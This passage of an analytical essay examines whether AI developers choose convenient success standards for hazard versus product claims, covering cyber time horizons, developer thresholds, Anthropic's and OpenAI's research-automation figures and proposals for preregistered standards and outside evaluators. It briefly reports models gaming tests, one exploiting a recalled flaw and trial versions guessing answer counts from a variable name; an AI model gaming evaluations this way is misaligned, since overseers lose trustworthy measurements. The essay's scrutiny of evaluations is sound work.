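In the same post, the AI Security Institute presents a time horizon for cyber tasks at a much stricter standard, 80% success. The time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. The institute had used a 50% standard for a similar chart in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025.

The institute also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, though it allows 100 million in its simulated attacks. It does this to compare models over time, and because the latest models succeed so often without the limit that it cannot calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do.

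Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes would greatly understate the danger. METR's 50% horizons for software tasks were usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons. If the same ratio held for the institute's tasks, Sonnet 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks of roughly an hour to an hour and a half, and an attacker who could retry would succeed on longer ones. The 80% figure is more relevant to someone who gets only one try at a monitored target, but the institute's tasks don't include monitoring.

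The institute uses the horizon to track the speed of progress, and an 80% standard is less of a problem for that purpose, because the 50% and 80% horizons have the same doubling time if they grow at the same pace. In November 2025, the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months for both. By February 2026, its estimate for the 80% horizon had fallen to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. METR found that the 50% horizon for software tasks grew much faster than the 80% horizon during 2025, which is a reason to keep checking both.

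The choice of standard doesn't matter when a model nearly always succeeds. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest short-form tasks, which would take experts more than eight hours, on every attempt and within the token limit. It would meet an at-least-once, 80% or every-time standard on those tasks. Its success rate on "The Last Ones" was at most 60%, so it would meet only the at-least-once standard there.

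### How developers word their thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects its member companies' cyber thresholds, including Google's, as of January 2026. Many mention zero-day flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Developer and level | Wording | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Effect on the world, by way of replacement |
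| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and builds working zero-day exploits, of every severity, in "many hardened real world critical systems" with no human involved, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Replacement, with no success rate |
| Anthropic | Able to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", including through new chains of zero-day exploits, complex malware or extensive intrusions that are hard to detect | Effect on the world or replacement |
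| Meta, Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and "reliable exploitation" of critical zero-day flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them | Replacement, with an unspecified rate |

None of these thresholds specifies a success rate, a number of attempts or a budget. OpenAI's Critical level requires exploits in many systems, so a single lucky success wouldn't be enough. But a model that found a working exploit in one attempt out of a hundred, for each of many systems, would arguably meet it. That reading is sensible for exploits, because an attacker can test them in private. A model can also reach the Critical level by carrying out a whole attack on a hardened target. This requires a more dependable model, because such targets are likely to have defenders who react to failures.

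Anthropic's wording was the easiest to meet in one respect, since a model could qualify by significantly enhancing an attack that people carry out. Asking how often such a model succeeds by itself would make little sense. However, the phrase about intrusions that are hard to detect implies some dependability, because an agent that fails noisily in nine out of ten attempts isn't hard to detect.

Meta's "reliable exploitation" can mean either that the exploit has to be reliable or that the agent does. Hackers call an exploit reliable if it works nearly every time someone uses it. An agent might write such an exploit only once in a hundred attempts, and the attacker could then use it over and over. Under the first reading, this occasional success would be enough to reach the threshold. That reading matches the threat much better, because the second could leave a dangerous model below the threshold.

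The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave developers to decide how much help is too much, and that the industry hasn't settled what combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Test scores are therefore only part of what developers use to judge a model. OpenAI cited both expert assessments and test results when it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model.

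Most of the frameworks focus on low-skilled attackers, and the Forum notes that they generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use a model. Occasional success is the right standard for low-skilled criminals because they can often choose among many poorly defended targets. A state-backed group that wants to get into one particular network needs dependable success more, but its specialists can repair a half-working exploit, so it could get dangerous help from a model that rarely finishes an attack by itself.

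## Whether developers pick the standard that suits their claim

If a threshold doesn't include a success rate, the developer can decide how much success is enough after seeing the results. The developer also writes the launch announcement, where a generous reading of those results helps sales. It could therefore pick whichever standard suits each claim, though that doesn't prove it did.

### What would count as evidence

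A developer that sets different standards for hazard claims and readiness claims is doing what the asymmetry thesis recommends, so the difference alone doesn't show that it chose the standards to suit its claims. Suppose an agent writes a working exploit in 30% of its attempts, when 2% is enough to make it dangerous and 99% is needed before anyone can leave it unsupervised. Under the thesis, the developer has to report that the agent is dangerous and that it isn't ready, both of which are bad for its business.

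It is suspicious when a developer does the reverse, denying the hazard because the agent doesn't succeed dependably, then advertising the same skill because the agent sometimes succeeds. The developer is then using the same 30% success rate to support two claims that help its business.

To show that a developer picks the standard that suits its claim, a critic needs two conflicting statements about the same skill, in roughly the same model, at about the same time. The statement denying a hazard has to rest on the model's success being undependable. A developer that denies the hazard because criminals can already buy software that does the job hasn't switched standards. Occasional success also has to be enough to cause the harm. If the harm takes a long chain of steps with no second chance, the developer can fairly cite undependable success.

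An advertisement can conflict with a risk finding only if it also implies a standard. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". This claim only compares Astra with other models and could be true of a model that failed most of the time, so it can't conflict with a finding that Astra is below some threshold.

The test would work best on cyberattacks, because occasional success is often enough for an attacker. But the most detailed pairs of statements that Anthropic and OpenAI have published are about AI research, where the case is less clear. One lucky success adds little to a company's rate of progress, but a model doesn't have to succeed every time to speed up researchers, because they can check much of the work and retry what fails.

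### Anthropic's 26% and its verdicts on research automation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology. The levels run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, it "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured.

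Two months earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had concluded that the model didn't cross its threshold for automated AI research, because the model was "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers and hadn't met its threshold for a dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month as the 26% figure, the company found no sustained doubling of progress.

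A model can lead 26% of research without doubling its pace. If the percentages are shares of researchers' time and the work Claude leads now takes them no time, that alone makes them only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The rest of the speedup depends on the roughly 64% of the work on which Claude collaborates. If researchers save a third of their time there and none on the last 10%, they work about 1.9 times as fast overall. If they save half, they work about 2.4 times as fast. The 26% is therefore weak evidence of whether progress has doubled, and the less dramatic figure for collaboration matters more.

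One outside estimate does put the speed-up above two. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who led the original time-horizon paper, estimated from this figure that coding agents more than double a researcher's output under all the standard economic models he used. He assumes that code is no more verbose than it was before 2025 and that each line is worth as much. He presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

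Even if Kwa is right, his estimate doesn't refute Anthropic's verdict, because the company's progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on researchers' output. If progress grew with the square root of research labour and computing power stayed the same, doubling the labour would speed up progress by only about 41%.

These two statements do not meet the test for selective choice of standards. Anthropic's 26% describes supervised work, so it is neither a claim of readiness nor an advertisement for unsupervised use. The denial rests partly on the measured pace of progress, not on how often Claude succeeds.

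The other reason, that Claude can't substitute for researchers, deserves more suspicion. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which contained an earlier version of this argument, didn't adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The same objection applies to Google DeepMind's replacement threshold. By July, Anthropic was also citing its threshold for acceleration, which at least partly addresses the objection.

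METR also criticised the staff survey behind Anthropic's reassuring hazard claim, which asked employees how they used the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence of the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and its own research had found that people answer such questions poorly. In another staff survey, with a more flattering result, Anthropic's employees reported a 50% gain in productivity. The same doubts apply to that figure, so a reader who discounts the first survey should discount it too.

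That survey is also evidence against opportunism, because most employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that when the company announced that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code, it acknowledged that human review had become the bottleneck. A developer trying to sell unsupervised agents would have little reason to publicise either fact.

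### Ruling out a model by comparison

For other models, Anthropic has relied on comparison with a more capable model. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 rested on the conclusion that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. In June, Anthropic (2026) ruled out the research threshold for Claude Sonnet 5 because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation.

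A company that clears a model by comparing it with a stronger one doesn't need a success standard for the comparison. If the stronger model is below the threshold and the tests rank the two correctly, the weaker one is below it too, whether the testers count single successes or dependable ones. But the argument then depends on the verdict for the strongest model, and an error there would carry over to every weaker model the company clears this way.

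The comparison also wasn't enough for Opus 5, whose research ability Anthropic judged comparable to that of Mythos 5. In February, thezvi had warned in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process for such judgments was breaking down and wasn't on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5. He still thought the company was right to release Opus 4.6. His complaint is about the reliability of the process, so it would apply even if every judgment so far had been correct.

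### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't state how often the system has to succeed. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade.

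The success rates are modest. OpenAI put its agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks at 35%. Over a six-month period, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of that length. If that share also applies to the 35%, the agents finished fewer than 18 in 100 such tasks without help.

The company used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 28 succeeded, 52 failed and 20 were unclear. Leaving out the unclear tasks gives a success rate of 35%, while the true rate could be from 28% to 48%.

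Much of the other evidence concerns how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published three days before the announcement, reported the company's hazard tests for the same kind of work. One test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve. Astra scored 78.05%, which would be 32 of the 41. OpenAI placed this score below its indicative threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement, noting that models still solve only a subset of the hard tasks and that research debugging was "not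 fully solved".

These two statements come closer than Anthropic's to choosing the standard that suits the claim. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal when its agents finished about a third of the longer tasks, often with help. Three days earlier, a 78% score on bugs that took people hours to days had been too low to meet a hazard threshold.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the "High" level for self-improvement was equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, which is a higher standard than an intern. The definition of the intern also includes human direction, so interventions don't contradict it. The success rates cover whichever agents the researchers were using, not Astra alone.

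The defence is weaker on what the 78% means. Researchers can often check a proposed fix by rerunning the experiment, so a second try may take little effort. If Astra had a 78% chance of solving each bug on each try, two independent tries would solve about 95% of the bugs, but if it always solved the same 32, a second try would add nothing. A threshold meant to detect faster research should depend on which of these cases is closer to the truth.

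The two statements are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI chose the standard to suit each claim. The evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI had presented the intern as able to work without direction, or had cited its interventions as the reason the hazard was absent.

### Verdicts that went against the developer

OpenAI has also warned of risks on incomplete evidence. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, and it confirmed that level before the model's release in September.

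OpenAI could have cited failures in the system card to argue otherwise. Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI relied instead on a wider set of evidence, including an internal test in which Astra found new flaws in a hardened operating system and wrote a working exploit within 12 hours.

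The scoring was also generous to the model, which is appropriate when testing for a hazard. ExploitBench is a set of 41 known flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra received full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts let it run code of its choosing, and it scored 100%. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because Astra may have seen old flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that.

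Google DeepMind reported early on that it couldn't rule out a dangerous level of help with weapons from Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. This also suggests that developers don't always choose the convenient standard, since one that did would have waited for clearer evidence before reporting this.

Such verdicts are better evidence of good faith when the developer gives something up. OpenAI provides an unusually concrete measure of what it gave up. After the August finding, it ran Astra only in more secure research environments, and in the following week the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI gave up some work on its best model, but the total computing power it used for this kind of training hardly changed.

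### Alarm as publicity

The computer scientist John Thickstun has replied that alarming claims can also serve as publicity. A company that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is telling customers that the model is very good with software. If he is right, admitting a hazard isn't always against a developer's interest, so it is weaker evidence of honesty than it appears.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its account of faster research over the same holiday weekend as an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the dangers of that acceleration. Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, remarked that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI". Artificial general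 intelligence (AGI) has long been the company's stated goal, so on his reading OpenAI also uses the frightening idea as a slogan.

Thickstun's reply explains some alarms better than others. Skill at hacking overlaps with skill at programming, which companies pay for. Hardly anyone would buy a model because it might help make a biological weapon, so Google DeepMind had little publicity to gain from its finding on Deep Think. Publicity also doesn't require a company to restrict its own researchers, although a restriction that leaves total computing power almost unchanged is a small sacrifice. A company could be motivated by both concern and publicity, since a sincere warning can still attract customers.

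The reply also makes the test harder to apply. If developers gain from exaggerating some hazards as well as from denying others, a count of admissions and denials can't measure their honesty.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Several explanations could account for the gap between what developers tell the public about hazards and what they claim for their products.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
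|---|---|
| Opportunism | Developers deny hazards for lack of dependable success, advertise on occasional success, and publish whichever rate helps |
| Principled difference | Developers accept hazards on occasional success even when that is costly, and don't offer undependable agents for unsupervised work |
| Different things measured | The two statements stop conflicting once somebody expresses them in the same units |
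| Thresholds revised as models approach them | Tests or thresholds change when scores get close, and the new ones are harder to reach |

OpenAI's treatment of cyberattacks fits the principled difference best. The company accepted the most serious risk level based on evidence that included failures, and it limited access to the model's full abilities. Given Thickstun's reply, OpenAI could still be acting opportunistically, but by exaggerating the danger, whereas the test looks for developers that understate it.

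Anthropic's research figures are consistent with the company having measured different things. Lines of code, the share of tasks that Claude leads, and the pace of progress measure successive stages of the same process, and a large gain at one stage can shrink before it reaches the next. But a developer can always find some difference between two measures, so this explanation is convincing only when one measure can be converted into the other, as it can for the 26%. METR's criticism of the February report shows that Anthropic's argument had a gap even after allowing for the difference between measures.

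The evidence on revised thresholds is mixed. OpenAI replaced its self-improvement tests partly because models were approaching the maximum score on one of them, Monorepo-Bench. Replacing such a test is sensible because it can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, but doing so at that point also lets a company set a higher bar. OpenAI dropped another test partly because some of its problems had no solution under test conditions.

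The company's biology tests are easier to judge. OpenAI retired two tests for its "Critical" level even though Astra was far below both thresholds. It scored 0% on one, where the threshold was 30%, and 11.27% on the other, where it was 90%. On the first, some trial versions of the model had guessed the number of right answers from the name of a variable. OpenAI had nothing to gain by replacing the old tests, because they already supported the reassuring verdict.

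It is hard to rule out that developers pick the standard that suits their claim, partly because outsiders see only what companies decide to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures. A developer could apply sound standards to every figure it releases and still mislead people by withholding others.

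Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of which success standards developers choose for which claims. The closest work is a survey of disclosure, the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related fields it examined (56%). With so much undisclosed, a study comparing risk claims with deployment claims could cover only the developers and skills for which both have been published. The few pairs compared here have the same limitation, and they come from companies that publish far more than most.

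To test whether developers pick the standard that suits their claim, researchers could remove the company's name from each statement, have several people independently record the success standard it implies, and only then match claims about hazards with claims about products. If the practice were common, denials that a model has a skill would use stricter standards than advertisements for the same skill much more often than the reverse. The researchers would also have to record how reliably a model must succeed for each hazard to arise, since a strict standard is correct for some hazards.

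### Standards fixed before testing

Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they begin, and developers could do the same for each hazard test. They would commit to a success rate, a number of attempts, a budget and the amount of human help allowed. For an exploit-writing test, they might specify that a model reaches the threshold if it solves any of 20 challenges within 200 attempts for less than $10,000.

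A readiness claim also needs a specific standard set in advance. If OpenAI had announced in 2025 that an "intern" must finish half of all three-day tasks with no more than one intervention each, readers in 2026 could have checked whether its system met that standard. With a looser definition, the company's claim is hard to disprove.

Commitments of this kind can force a developer to act on a meaningless result, because testers sometimes discover that a task has no solution, that a model has seen the answers, or that every new model gets full marks. A better rule would let developers change tests but require them to run the old and new tests on the same model and publish both results. OpenAI came close to this in biology, where it reported Astra's scores on the tests it was retiring alongside those on their replacements.

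### Publishing both rates

Publishing both the at-least-once rate and the every-time rate would stop a developer from choosing between them. For Irregular's tests of long hacking operations, the Astra card reports the at-least-once rate and the average success rate, but not the every-time rate. Astra solved 9 of 10 challenges at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, so it averaged about 66% on the nine it solved. An every-time rate would show whether it could solve any of the nine dependably.

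For research agents, a third figure, the success rate without human intervention, is just as useful. OpenAI could publish it for each length of task, along with the share of tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Neither figure would reveal anything sensitive about how the models work.

If an announcement relies on a model's performance at a kind of work that the company's safety framework covers, the hazard assessment should also report that result. The developer could still interpret the result generously, but anyone could then compare the interpretations in the two documents.

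### Outside evaluators

A developer that fixes its standards and publishes both rates can still choose an easy test. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let several outside organisations place evaluators inside the company, with access to its processes, systems and data comparable to that of employees. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the main measurements, according to Raj.

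In its review of the February risk report, METR found faults in an argument that the company had accepted, including one about which level of automation is dangerous. But this outside review didn't appear until May, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Evaluators inside the company could raise such objections before the developer reaches a verdict.

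Embedded evaluators still depend on the company for access, and probably for the chance to return. They would be more useful if they could publish without approval and checked the definitions in product announcements as well as those in hazard tests.

OpenAI wants the law to require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Companies would then withhold fewer figures, but unless the law also set common definitions, each would still decide for itself what "leads", "intern" and "success" mean.
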